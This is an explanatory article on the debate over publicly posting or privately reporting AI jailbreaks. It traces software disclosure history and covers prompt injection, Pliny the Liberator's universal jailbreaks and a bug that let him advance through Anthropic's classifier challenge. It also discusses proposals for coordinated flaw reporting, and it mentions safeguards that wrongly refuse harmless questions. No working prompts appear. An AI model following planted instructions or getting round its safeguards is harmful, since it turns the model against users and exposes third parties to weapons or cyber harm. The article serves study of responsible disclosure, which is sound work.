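# Public posting versus private reporting of AI jailbreaks

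## Jailbreaks, and how software flaws came to be disclosed

A jailbreak is an input that gets an artificial intelligence (AI) model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. Jailbreaks mostly involve large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Outsiders keep finding them, even in the most advanced models, and disagree about whether to publish the method, report it privately to the model's developer, or keep it secret. Much the same dispute over software flaws began in the late 1980s, and people on every side of the AI debate use its precedents to support their arguments.

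### What counts as a jailbreak

Suppose a company has trained its AI homework helper for children never to swear. A pupil who finds a wording that makes it swear has jailbroken it. Now suppose a parent asks the helper to summarise a web page where somebody has planted a line telling AI models to praise a certain brand of pencil. If the summary recommends the pencils, that is prompt injection, in which hostile text in material a model reads makes the model act against its user's interests.

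An ordinary software bug is a mistake in code. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes one that let anyone check out of an online shop for zero dollars, which the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported to the shop in April 2026. A programmer can fix a bug like this by finding and rewriting the faulty lines, but the homework helper has no such lines because it was trained to avoid swearing.

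The terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" are not used consistently. Simon Willison, who coined "prompt injection", confined it to attacks that mix untrusted text into a trusted prompt written by an application's developer, a definition that *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. But two standard catalogues of attacks, OWASP's list of risks for language models and MITRE ATLAS, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, as Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out. The difference matters for disclosure because the victim of a prompt injection is the user, who would want a warning, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and anyone harmed is usually somebody else.

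Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to stop misuse, and they come in layers. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Safety classifiers are separate models that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks* describes both layers and their drawback, which is that they also turn away harmless questions, such as those of a nuclear physics student. Developers also monitor use, by keeping records and checking them for abuse, and limit who can access which capabilities. A classifier can still block a jailbreak that defeats refusal training, and someone who gets past both may lose their account once the monitoring team notices.

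The outer layers of safeguards can matter more than the model's own tendency to refuse. Anthropic gives vetted security professionals access with fewer blocks, and it tested the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, under the settings for different users. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results for ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each. With ordinary access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. In the lowest tier of vetted access, they stopped 46 at some point, and four succeeded. In the next tier up, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

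Jailbreaks also differ in reach. A universal jailbreak is one method that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests, while a narrow jailbreak works only on a few. A transferable jailbreak also works on models from other developers. Universal jailbreaks are not rare: Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that research by one of them turned up tens to hundreds in two of four leading models. (Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety training programme, and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.)

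How much damage a jailbreak can do depends on its uplift, meaning what it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools and information already allow. A jailbreak that makes a homework helper swear provides no uplift. The serious worry is about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

### From quiet reports to full disclosure

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw quietly told the vendor, the company that made the software. In 1988 the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University set up the body now called the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). According to the security writer Bruce Schneier, people who found flaws reported them to CERT/CC, which verified them, alerted the vendors, and published the details once a fix was available (Schneier (2001), in *Crypto-Gram*). The obvious weakness was that if publication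 waited for the fix, a vendor that never produced one faced no publicity.

People who had lost patience started Bugtraq, a mailing list, in 1993. They meant it as an open forum where anyone could discuss security holes in full, on the theory, as USENIX (1999) put it, that security improves only when people understand the problems that exist. Publishing a flaw at once, with its details and without waiting for a fix, is called full disclosure. Schneier became its best-known defender. He argued that secrecy works only if attackers cannot find the flaw on their own and companies will spend money fixing flaws nobody has heard of, and he did not believe either condition held.

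CERT also had defenders, some of them on Bugtraq. The internet engineer Paul Vixie thought the hostility was misplaced and described what generally happened (Vixie (1994), in *Re: Pro Disclosure*). An attacker finds a hole and many others use it. Eventually a defender notices and tells CERT, which tells the vendors. Some vendors write a patch and others ignore the matter. CERT then announces that the hole exists, without details, and the remaining attackers learn of it and use it too. This was an odd defence, because Vixie conceded to the critics that some vendors did nothing and that attackers often knew first. His point was that vendors who hear early can at least do something.

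Opponents of publishing flaws worried about who would read the details. Marcus Ranum, a security researcher, told the Black Hat conference that his profession should keep flaws secret and stop building tools that exploit them, according to Duo Security's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*. He wanted to thwart unskilled attackers who relied on other people's work. Many practitioners came to accept both sides of the argument. Securosis' *Research Revisited* concedes that full disclosure helps attackers but holds that vendors would ignore security without the threat of disclosure.

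Publishing flaws also helped hackers build careers. Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats* traces how they turned themselves into employable experts in the 1990s, partly by negotiating the terms on which they could publish flaws openly.

### The compromise, and its shrinking deadlines

The dispute over how to disclose software flaws led to coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first reports a flaw privately, then publishes it after a fix or an agreed period. The time before the flaw is made public is called the embargo. CERT adopted a fixed 45-day embargo, according to NewsFactor Network's *Full disclosure how much security info is too much*.

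Project Zero, a Google team that began work in 2014 and looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' products, set the deadline that became the reference point. Google's researchers had for over a decade used an older form of coordinated disclosure in which the vendor alone chose the date. Google Project Zero (2019) recalled that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team therefore gave vendors 90 days, then published the flaw whether or not it had been fixed. Apple and Microsoft both missed the deadline early on, and the team published their unfixed flaws. Amid complaints, it added a 14-day grace period in February 2015 for patches already scheduled, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). From 2021 it followed a "90+30" rule, which gave vendors 90 days to produce a patch and, if they met that deadline, gave users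 30 more days to install it before the team published the details.

By July 2025, Google Project Zero had made 2,131 reports with a 90-day deadline and had published 95 of them without a patch, so about 95.5 per cent were fixed in time. This shows that most vendors can meet a deadline, but not how quickly they would have fixed the flaws without one. Project Zero's before-and-after evidence is more limited: one vendor responded 40 per cent faster over seven years, and another began issuing security updates twice as often.

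Project Zero replaced the 90+30 rule on 13 November 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. The team now publishes 90 days after its report whether or not a fix exists, and the period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) attributes the change to language models, which help attackers find the same bug during the embargo and shorten the time it takes to turn a patch into a working attack. The models have also raised the number of bugs so much that negotiating with vendors over each one has become unmanageable.

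The shop told Anand he was the eleventh person in six weeks to report the zero-dollar checkout bug. In another case, he used a language model to turn a published patch into a working attack in 30 minutes.

Three days after Project Zero, Anthropic cut its deadline for serious bugs from 90 days to 30, for reports sent from 1 January 2027. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) cites the same worry about rediscovery. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* makes explicit that the policy covers bugs Anthropic reports to others and generally not bugs that outsiders report to Anthropic. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) had instead left the company's timelines open-ended by default. Not all of the people who have to write the fixes are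 persuaded by the shorter deadlines. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects software maintainers to burn out and give up.

Bug bounty programmes introduced payment for outsiders who report flaws under set terms. HackerOne, a company founded in 2012 that runs such programmes for others, had brokered fixes for more than 19,100 bugs by March 2016, according to the careers site Vault. Bounties often include safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. Increasingly, they also include a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids finders to discuss their findings without the company's consent. The AI bounties for CBRN jailbreaks have included NDAs. An indefinite NDA removes the date after which researchers may publish, the part of the compromise they had fought for. Under Google's *Expanding Transparency*,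 however, the company will automatically publish reports that are submitted on or after 1 December 2026 and earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix.

### One disclosure, step by step

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into stages, illustrated here with an imaginary photo viewer with a flaw that lets a doctored picture take over the computer.

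On day 0 the finder reports the flaw to the vendor, with a description and a sample picture. This process assumes that only one vendor is responsible, which isn't always true. For Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that affected several manufacturers, Project Zero extended its deadline to 216 days. A jailbreak that transfers between models involves several responsible developers from the start, and a finder bound by one developer's NDA may not be free to tell the others.

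To confirm a reported software flaw, an analyst at the vendor opens the picture that carries the attack, sees it work, and ranks the flaw against other reports. This depends on the flaw being reproducible. But language models choose their words partly by chance, so the same jailbreak can work on one attempt and fail on the next. Judging whether the answer was dangerous may also require a chemist.

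The vendor's programmers patch the code, and the finder checks the patch. The process assumes that the patch ends the flaw, but even in software it sometimes doesn't. ZDNet's *Google Project Zero shifts to full 90-day disclosures to improve patch uptake* quotes Project Zero's manager, Tim Willis, complaining of vendors "papering over the cracks". With a jailbreak, the developer may block the reported wording while close variants still work, though how often this happens is disputed. When a vendor declines to fix a flaw, Project Zero's rule has been to publish the details and treat the flaw as an ordinary bug, open to discussion. Applying that rule to a dangerous jailbreak that nobody can fully fix would mean posting it.

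In the advisory, the vendor and finder tell the public what was wrong. Under 90+30, the details of the photo-viewer flaw would have come out on day 77. Under the present rule they come out on day 90, and under the 2028 rule on day 30, more than two weeks before the patch. Publishing them rests on the assumption that they help defenders more than attackers. Project Zero has long argued that publishing an unfixed bug does little harm because its reports usually cover only one part of a working attack, and an attacker must build the rest. An attacker may be able to use a published jailbreak without building anything more.

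**Installation.** Users of the photo viewer become safer only when they install the patch, a point Willis has made repeatedly. A model that runs on the developer's own servers doesn't need this step, because the developer changes the system for everyone at once. This is an advantage over ordinary software, but it also removes a reason to publish an advisory, since users have nothing to install and some of them are the attackers.

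### The options and the people who argue about them

Posting a jailbreak publicly is full disclosure. Reporting it to the developer is the first step of coordinated disclosure, though whether publication follows depends on the reporting terms. Withholding means permanently keeping the method from the public, perhaps while announcing that it exists. Software has a partial precedent for such announcements. In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of publicly naming the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report, without technical details (Willis (2025)). People also combine these options, for instance by reporting a jailbreak first and later publishing a description too general to copy.

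Hobbyist jailbreakers work for fun and for standing among their peers, and many post on X. Academics need to publish, in enough detail for others to check the result. Security firms sell testing and protection, so a published finding also serves as advertising. Independent evaluators such as FAR.AI test models before release and depend on developers for access. The developers receive the reports, decide how severe they are, and have reputations to protect.

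These interests make some positions more comfortable than others, but they don't determine which position someone takes. FAR.AI works with the developers, yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs narrow enough to let a finder describe a jailbreak in general terms once it has been fixed or a set period has passed.

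## The case for posting jailbreaks openly

People who post jailbreaks have revived the old arguments for full disclosure and added a new one. Bugtraq's supporters wanted publicity because it got flaws fixed. Many of today's posters believe that nobody can properly fix the weaknesses of language models, and that keeping quiet until a fix arrives therefore achieves nothing.

### When no patch is coming

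The security researcher Michael Bargury makes the fullest version of this argument in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (April 2025). He was writing about prompt injection against AI agents, models that can act for a user, for instance by operating a web browser. Developers were asking researchers to report successful injections privately. Bargury applauded the reporting programmes but rejected the implication that responsible people report privately and don't share in public.

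A developer who receives such a report can block the prompt it contains. Bargury complains that another prompt will work just as well, and that somebody often finds one the same day. Users are no safer, but they now believe the problem is gone. The underlying weakness is a design choice. An attacker who takes control of an agent can do anything the agent could do for its user, so making an agent more powerful also makes it more dangerous. Bargury therefore calls a successful injection a demonstration and not a vulnerability, because it illustrates a risk the developer chose to take, not a mistake a programmer could correct.

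He compares prompts to malware. A general-purpose computer runs whatever programs it is given, including malicious ones, and nobody treats each new virus as a flaw to report privately to Microsoft or Apple. Defenders tell each other about it as quickly as they can, through shared services such as VirusTotal. Nobody says malware is "fixed" because one sample is on a blocklist.

Bargury makes an exception for architectural flaws, because developers sometimes take a risk without realising it. For example, if an email assistant will forward any message to any address without asking its user, the developer can add a confirmation step, so a private report is worthwhile. He thinks the report should describe the design rather than the prompt that exposed it.

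Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, also tells developers to fix the application around the model, but he makes an exception for about 5 per cent of cases. One is an AI analyst that reads security logs and raises alerts. An attacker who plants text in the logs could make it ignore a real intrusion, and the only remedy would be for a person to review every alert. Thacker calls this a vulnerability because no architectural change can prevent it. Bargury rejects the term for much the same reason, so the two agree on the engineering but define "vulnerability" differently.

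Some history supports the claim that embargoes protect nobody. The security company Preamble privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and released its report on 22 September, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). OpenAI had no quick fix, and by then other researchers had found the weakness independently and made it famous on Twitter, as Preamble recalls elsewhere. Users went more than four months without a patch or a warning. In August 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger published a series of flaws in AI products that he had first reported privately. Willison found in *The Summer of Johann* that vendors had not fixed an alarming number of them. By June 2026 the researchers Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell were still describing the defence against injection as whack-a-mole,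 in work that Willison (2026) discusses.

The security writer Disesdi Susanna Cox accepts that these attacks have no patch but draws the opposite conclusion. She argues that publishing a prompt therefore makes nobody safer and gives attackers a working example from which they can generate endless variants. Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, quotes her at length and replies that defences that stop 50 to 90 per cent of attacks are still worth having, and that people build them by studying real attacks. He adds that competent attackers already know how to automate the search for new prompts. His evidence that shared attack techniques help defenders more than attackers is thin, though. He had his own AI system research the question, and he describes the results as mixed but favouring his view.

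Miessler's reply also weakens the posters' argument, because they can't easily maintain both that examples help defenders improve and that advance notice to the developer is worthless. If a defender can halve the risk by studying an attack, a developer who hears of it early can do the same before the public learns of it, so an embargo has a use. Miessler, in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, a separate answer to Thacker, wants defenders to treat injection as an active vulnerability even while it remains unsolved.

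### From hijacked agents to jailbroken chatbots

Bargury was writing about attacks on users. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so each part of his argument needs testing before anyone applies it to jailbreaks.

The claim that nobody can fix the problem partly applies to jailbreaks. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that his team could still jailbreak every leading model (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*). But for some models, the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. That increase falls far short of a patch, but it is much more progress than the same-day replacement Bargury describes would suggest.

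His point about informed choice is weaker. Someone who sees an email agent hijacked in a public demonstration can switch the agent off or keep it away from confidential messages. The people whom a chemical weapon would injure can't protect themselves this way, and they may never have used the model. Publishing the jailbreak informs the people who could use it, a few of whom may want the weapon.

The comparison with malware also has weaknesses. Bargury notes in passing that defenders actually publish a malware sample's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. A scanner can use the hash to recognise the malware, but nobody can rebuild the malware from it. Anyone can use a jailbreak that is posted in full, and posting only its hash would be pointless because changing one word produces a different hash. Defenders also usually get their malware from attacks, so at least one attacker already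 has it, whereas a jailbreak that a researcher discovers may be new to everybody.

Part of the argument still holds. The company that sells the AI homework helper is in much the same position as Bargury's agent user: it didn't build the underlying model, it will be blamed when the helper swears, and it would like to know how easily that happens. The exception for architecture also applies. If a developer had accidentally left its safety classifier off in one of its apps, a private report would lead to a real fix.

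People who post jailbreaks respond to the worry about third parties by saying that a determined attacker has other options. Anyone can download an open model and modify it, and The New York Times' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) describes a tool that removes such a model's safeguards with very little effort. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the paper that this was very complicated a year earlier and that people could now do it from a phone. This is a good argument for tasks that open models can do, but it doesn't cover capabilities that only the newest closed models have, which their developers most want to guard.

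### What users and buyers are entitled to know

Bargury places every agent on a spectrum between power and risk, and thinks an organisation's defenders deserve to know where its agents fall. Developers choose that position for their customers, who face the consequences. If the developer also controls what customers hear about failures, customers can't judge whether the product is worth the risk.

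Developers' own conduct gives this argument some support. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes companies that rewarded researchers for finding flaws in agents and were then reluctant to publish them. Reports can also go unpublished when no company's product is obviously at fault. In *unofficial publication* (2025), a participant in an autumn 2024 red-teaming exercise (an organised attempt to break a system to test it) recounts that the team's report on the weaknesses it found never came out. The public learned of the work in August 2025 from an article in *Wired*.

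The writer Tim Boucher argues that because companies deploy AI at a scale that affects everyone, everyone has a right to know about its known flaws. He distinguishes acute harms, such as a data breach with identifiable victims, from diffuse ones, such as a biased system that slightly disadvantages many people. Most failures he has come across were diffuse, and he thinks societies resolve those through public argument. He accepts that people who find flaws that could cause acute harm may do better to report them privately first. His reasoning therefore supports publishing evidence of a chatbot's bias much more strongly than publishing a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon, since the jailbreak would threaten acute harm.

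A right to know that a product fails is also not a right to the prompt that makes it fail. A buyer choosing between two chatbots needs to know how often and how badly each one breaks, and can learn this without seeing the prompts. Bargury replies that organisations don't make informed choices about AI risk until somebody shows them "visceral examples". A recording with the prompt hidden might be visceral enough, but viewers would have to trust its maker, and the developer could dismiss it as a fake or a fluke. If the prompt is published, anyone can check it by typing it in.

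### Pressure on developers, and checks on their claims

In Boucher's experience, companies leave obviously broken things unfixed because they put growth first. Researchers who report only in private let them play down a flaw and carry on. The same complaint led to the creation of Bugtraq, but whether AI developers respond better to publicity has to be settled with evidence.

However, embarrassing vendors may produce the wrong kind of fix. The quickest response to a viral jailbreak is to block the wording that went viral, which gives users the false reassurance Bargury objects to. He hopes instead that public scrutiny will push vendors to hold back powerful but risky features. He doubts they will do so otherwise, and they can do it even if no one has found a patch.

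Public demonstrations also test what developers say about safety. Companies do their own red teaming, but Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village at the hacker conference Def Con, dismissed current practice as "B.S." in Fortune's *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (2025). He argued that the processes for tracking models' flaws are themselves flawed, and that there will always be problems nobody thought to look for. Outsiders who try whatever occurs to them may find some of those problems.

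A public jailbreak can easily seem to prove more than it does. OpenAI released GPT-4o at about 10:30 one morning in May 2024, and a jailbreak was on X by 2:29 that afternoon. VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024) gives explicit song lyrics and attempts to diagnose X-rays as examples of what it unlocked. These examples refute a claim that the safeguards hold in general, but they are little evidence about requests for help with weapons, which developers guard against more heavily. Davies found that getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Posters can fairly reply that developers invite the confusion by rarely publishing such figures by category.

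### Pliny the Liberator

A pseudonymous hobbyist known as Pliny the Prompter, and later as Pliny the Liberator, created the GPT-4o jailbreak. He is the best-known open poster and specialises in universal jailbreaks. Until early 2026, he usually broke each major model soon after its release and posted the method on X, where anybody could copy it, but in July 2026 he decided to hold one back. He also founded BASI, a Discord community where people learn jailbreaking from one another. It had about 40,000 members by December 2025, when he and his collaborator John V gave a long interview in Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025).

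His reasons are partly personal. He told VentureBeat that he intensely dislikes hearing that he can't do something, and that each jailbreak feels like a personal victory over a company's resources. He also called public disclosure a public service that does part of the companies' job for them, and said red teaming was the best chance of finding harmful vulnerabilities and patching them in time. Yet in the same interview he described guardrails as relatively fruitless and said that, to his knowledge, nobody had ever fully patched one of his jailbreaks. These two positions are hard to reconcile unless he posts jailbreaks to persuade companies to give up on guardrails.

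By the time of the podcast, he was arguing for roughly that. He said that developers who add layers of filters make their models less capable and less creative, and that an experienced attacker will switch to another model. Latent Space summarises his view of guardrails as "security theater". He wants safety work to happen in the physical world and in the systems around a model, for instance by stopping an agent from leaking someone's grandmother's credit card number. Apart from security, he regards jailbreaking as a matter of free speech and free information, and expects people's minds to become so entangled with AI models that restricting the models will restrict the people.

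Someone who doesn't share that principle can still accept the engineering advice. The argument is weakest where it concludes that filters are useless because they can be beaten. A filter that takes an attacker seven hours to beat will deter some people, and developers also worry about attackers less seasoned than the ones Pliny has in mind.

He and his colleagues are also less strict about openness in practice than their slogans suggest. They belong to BT6, a group of 28 hackers that professes radical transparency and presses clients to publish the data from its tests. Some clients insist on secrecy. John V said "we're open source up until we can't be," explaining that the group accepts those terms if the alternative is never touching the newest technology.

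### The dispute over Anthropic's challenge

In February 2025 Pliny and Anthropic argued over who should benefit from jailbreaks that the public produces. Anthropic had built new safety classifiers to block answers about CBRN weapons, and from 3 to 10 February it invited anyone to try to bypass them in an eight-level challenge. Some people resented the invitation. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quotes one Twitter user who asked why the community should work without reward so that Anthropic could make more money from closed models.

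Pliny told Latent Space that he had passed about four levels when the site stopped giving him new questions. He said he resubmitted his old answer, the automated judge kept accepting it, and he reached the end. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* confirms that a bug let participants, including him, advance without jailbreaking the model. Anthropic fixed the bug, said nobody had won yet, and invited people to try again. Pliny, back at the first level, asked what was in it for him and whether Anthropic would release the data it was collecting from volunteers.

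Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels of its jailbreak challenge with different jailbreaks, and $20,000 to the first to do it with a single universal one, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Pliny had said he would take part only if the data became public, and he sat the contest out. He says Anthropic never released the data.

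His demand was milder than his reputation suggests, and close to coordinated disclosure. He told the podcast that the release could come after a delay, and that he didn't mind people withholding a dataset from a hostile country. He could also cite HackAPrompt, a jailbreaking competition that agreed to publish the data from a track named after him.

But Anthropic's data was an unusually hard case for openness. According to The Decoder, Anthropic researcher Jan Leike said on 9 February that the effort had involved about 300,000 messages and an estimated 3,700 hours, and that one participant had broken all eight levels, though nobody had yet done so with a universal jailbreak. Publishing everything would have meant publishing the successful attempts, possibly along with the model's answers about weapons. Anthropic could have released the failed attempts, or waited to publish until it had replaced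 the classifiers. Either would have given the volunteers something to learn from, and the danger of some of the data is not a reason to withhold all of it.

### What defenders learn from posted examples

The same classifiers are an example of how published jailbreaks can help defenders. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) names one of Pliny's public methods among the universal jailbreaks the classifiers were meant to stop. VentureBeat reports that the researchers generated 10,000 attack prompts, including many of the most effective in circulation. The classifiers cut the success rate of these prompts from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Pliny's method was not among the attacks that succeeded in a two-month bounty before the public challenge.

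Posting the template seems to have helped Anthropic defend against it, although a company can also learn from a private report. But Pliny says he got through the first levels of the February challenge with a modified version of the template Anthropic had trained against.

Usually only the developer who receives a private report learns from it, while rival developers, academics and small security firms can also learn from a public post. John V claims that several AI security start-ups copy material from the BASI server to build their products. Attackers can read the server too, and nobody in this argument has measured which group benefits more. As a partial remedy, Miessler suggests describing techniques or new classes of attack but withholding the exact prompts that worked against a client, which he says his colleagues already do.

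### What posters gain

Posting jailbreaks brings fame, which can lead to work. Pliny has more than 100,000 followers on X, according to the admiring profile *The man who breaks every AI in hours*, which also quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky saying in January 2025 that no AI company on Earth could stop Pliny for 24 hours. Pliny was doing paid red teaming by 2024, though he says he has turned down many temptations and never meant to get rich. Cox made these rewards part of her case against publishing. She included a jibe at the "celebrity" red teamer who does an attacker's work for him, and Miessler thought her argument would have been stronger without it.

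A person's motive for posting a jailbreak doesn't affect whether it works, but it helps predict which jailbreaks people will post. Audiences reward whoever breaks a famous model first, so the public record probably contains many launch-day jailbreaks and less of the slow, specialised work of getting past weapons-related safeguards.

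## The case for reporting to developers first

When someone posts a jailbreak on X, the model's developer learns about it at the same time as everyone who might want to use it. People who favour reporting to developers first often share the posters' complaints about secretive companies, but they want the developer to have time to block the method before strangers copy it.

### What a head start is worth

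Barton-Cooper and Gleave hold that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Google has said that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, pointing to methods that let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If they are right, a report can help developers block more than the single prompt it contains. Reports would be much less useful if jailbreaks are like the prompt injections Bargury described, where a replacement often turns up the same day.

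Suppose a developer needs five days to train its safety classifier to recognise a new jailbreak. If the finder posts the jailbreak on Monday, anyone can use it until Saturday. If the finder reports it on Monday and waits until Saturday to post it, only people who discovered it independently can use it in the meantime, and it no longer works by the time others read about it. Posting it on Monday wouldn't stop those independent discoverers either, though it might push the developer to finish the fix sooner.

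When the developer runs the model on its own servers, the fix also reaches everyone at once, but the developer can't alter copies that people have downloaded.

The head start loses its value if somebody else finds the same jailbreak and uses it, a worry that led Project Zero to shorten its deadlines. It also achieves nothing if the developer ignores the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers often make reporting difficult and promise nothing in return, which is partly why they want better channels. They cite Anthropic's warning that a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid ways to report it.

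### When one jailbreak works on several models

Choosing between posting and reporting is harder when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. A public post warns every affected developer but also reveals the method to attackers. Reporting it to only one company keeps the method quiet but leaves the other companies exposed. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called the situation "a little bit of the Wild West" in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Some people post their methods on X, some tell only one of the affected companies, and others stay silent because they fear a ban or prosecution for breaking the terms of use.

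The company that receives a report has little reason to pass it on. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models could plausibly have the same weakness. Someone who finds a flaw therefore has to contact each company separately, and the forms have little in common. OpenAI's bug bounty form had 7 fields, while the one run by MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI, had 53. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.

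According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), a conscientious person who finds a flaw might need to tell a dozen organisations, and filling in the forms could take a day or more. Posting on X takes a minute and reaches all of them.

### The GPT-3.5 leak and the proposal of March 2025

Some researchers had already shown that the disclosure timetable used for software could work for a language model. In July 2023 a team including Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini found a way to make ChatGPT, then running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, recite passages from its training data, some of which contained people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August, waited 90 days, and published the attack on 28 November in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They also sent their findings to the makers of the other models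 they had studied.

The people at risk were those whose details had leaked, so the case was closer to a privacy breach than to a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon. OpenAI also couldn't simply remove the underlying weakness. The researchers said that blocking their particular attack was easy, but stopping a model from memorising its training data was not. They published anyway when the 90 days were up, which would be much harder to defend if the model had been reproducing instructions for a nerve agent.

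Some of the people who found the GPT-3.5 flaw joined Longpre in a wider proposal with 34 authors, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises its three parts: a standard report, better treatment of people who report flaws, and a centre that passes reports to everyone affected.

The standard report would identify the system and the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and list the policies it breaks. It would also state how often the bad answer appears, which a developer can't determine from a single screenshot. For example, a homework helper that swears once in 200 attempts is a different problem from one that swears every other time.

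Under the proposal, developers would set up a programme for receiving these reports, with a way to submit them anonymously and follow what happens next. Many companies offer only an email address. The programme would cover safety problems as well as security flaws. It would also include safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against a tester unless the company had evidence that the tester broke its published rules. Terms of service often forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and a company could read either ban broadly enough to threaten an honest tester.

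The third part of the proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send each report to the developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies that need it, and eventually to the public. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how tags could direct reports to the right recipients. Meta would subscribe to reports tagged with its model "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to those tagged as affecting cybersecurity. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the length of the embargo and handle requests to extend it. This would take the decision away from both the developer, which might prefer to wait forever, and the finder, who might be impatient.

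In 2024, Sven Cattell, the founder of the AI Village, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee proposed "coordinated flaw disclosure" for AI, which would extend the software industry's disclosure process beyond security bugs. Hackers at that year's Def Con tried it. Longpre and colleagues recount that participants received a description of what the model was meant to do, submitted reports with statistical evidence, and could take disputes to an independent panel. The trial suggests that outsiders can produce reports in this form, though nobody there had to handle a jailbreak too dangerous to show the panel.

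### Four measures now, and a clearing house later

The 2025 proposal covered every kind of flaw, including bad mental health advice. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave adapted the idea to jailbreaks, particularly those that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. They ask developers for four measures that need no new institution.

Developers should narrow their NDAs so that finders must keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but can notify governments and any other developer whose model the jailbreak affects. Developers should also publish the rubric they use to grade severity, in enough detail for a biologist or a security specialist to judge whether a finding qualifies. Ideally, an independent expert would hear appeals. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics.

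Reporting programmes should also stay open all year and cover a wide range of harms. Some now run for only a month or two and cover a single product. Finally, developers should regularly exchange jailbreak data and defences. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has already brokered an agreement to share such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use this agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it.

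All four measures leave the developers in charge of grading reports about their own products. For the medium term, the two therefore propose a clearing house, an independent organisation with four functions:

- It would accept reports throughout the year, after checking who the submitters are.
- It would grade each jailbreak against one rubric, with outside specialists confirming whether the answers are really dangerous.
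- It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and help the developers share defences.
- After the embargo it would help finders publish with credit, pay them from a fund supplied by the developers, and release statistics on each model's jailbreaks and how long the fixes took.

The statistics would let buyers compare how often models fail and how quickly their developers respond, and would be more reliable than the developers' advertising or a viral screenshot.

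### FLARE-AI

Longpre, Ghosh and the computer scientist Elaine Zhu released Flaw Reporting for AI (FLARE-AI) on 1 July 2026. This open-source website turns a description of a flaw into a standard report and is designed to send it to several organisations at once.

The reporting site first asks whether the flaw has already harmed anyone, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, which can be illegal even to possess, the site refuses the report and directs the person to the proper authorities. Everyone else fills in six required fields and can complete up to 30. The site then suggests recipients, and the reporter either chooses among them or downloads the report and sends it personally.

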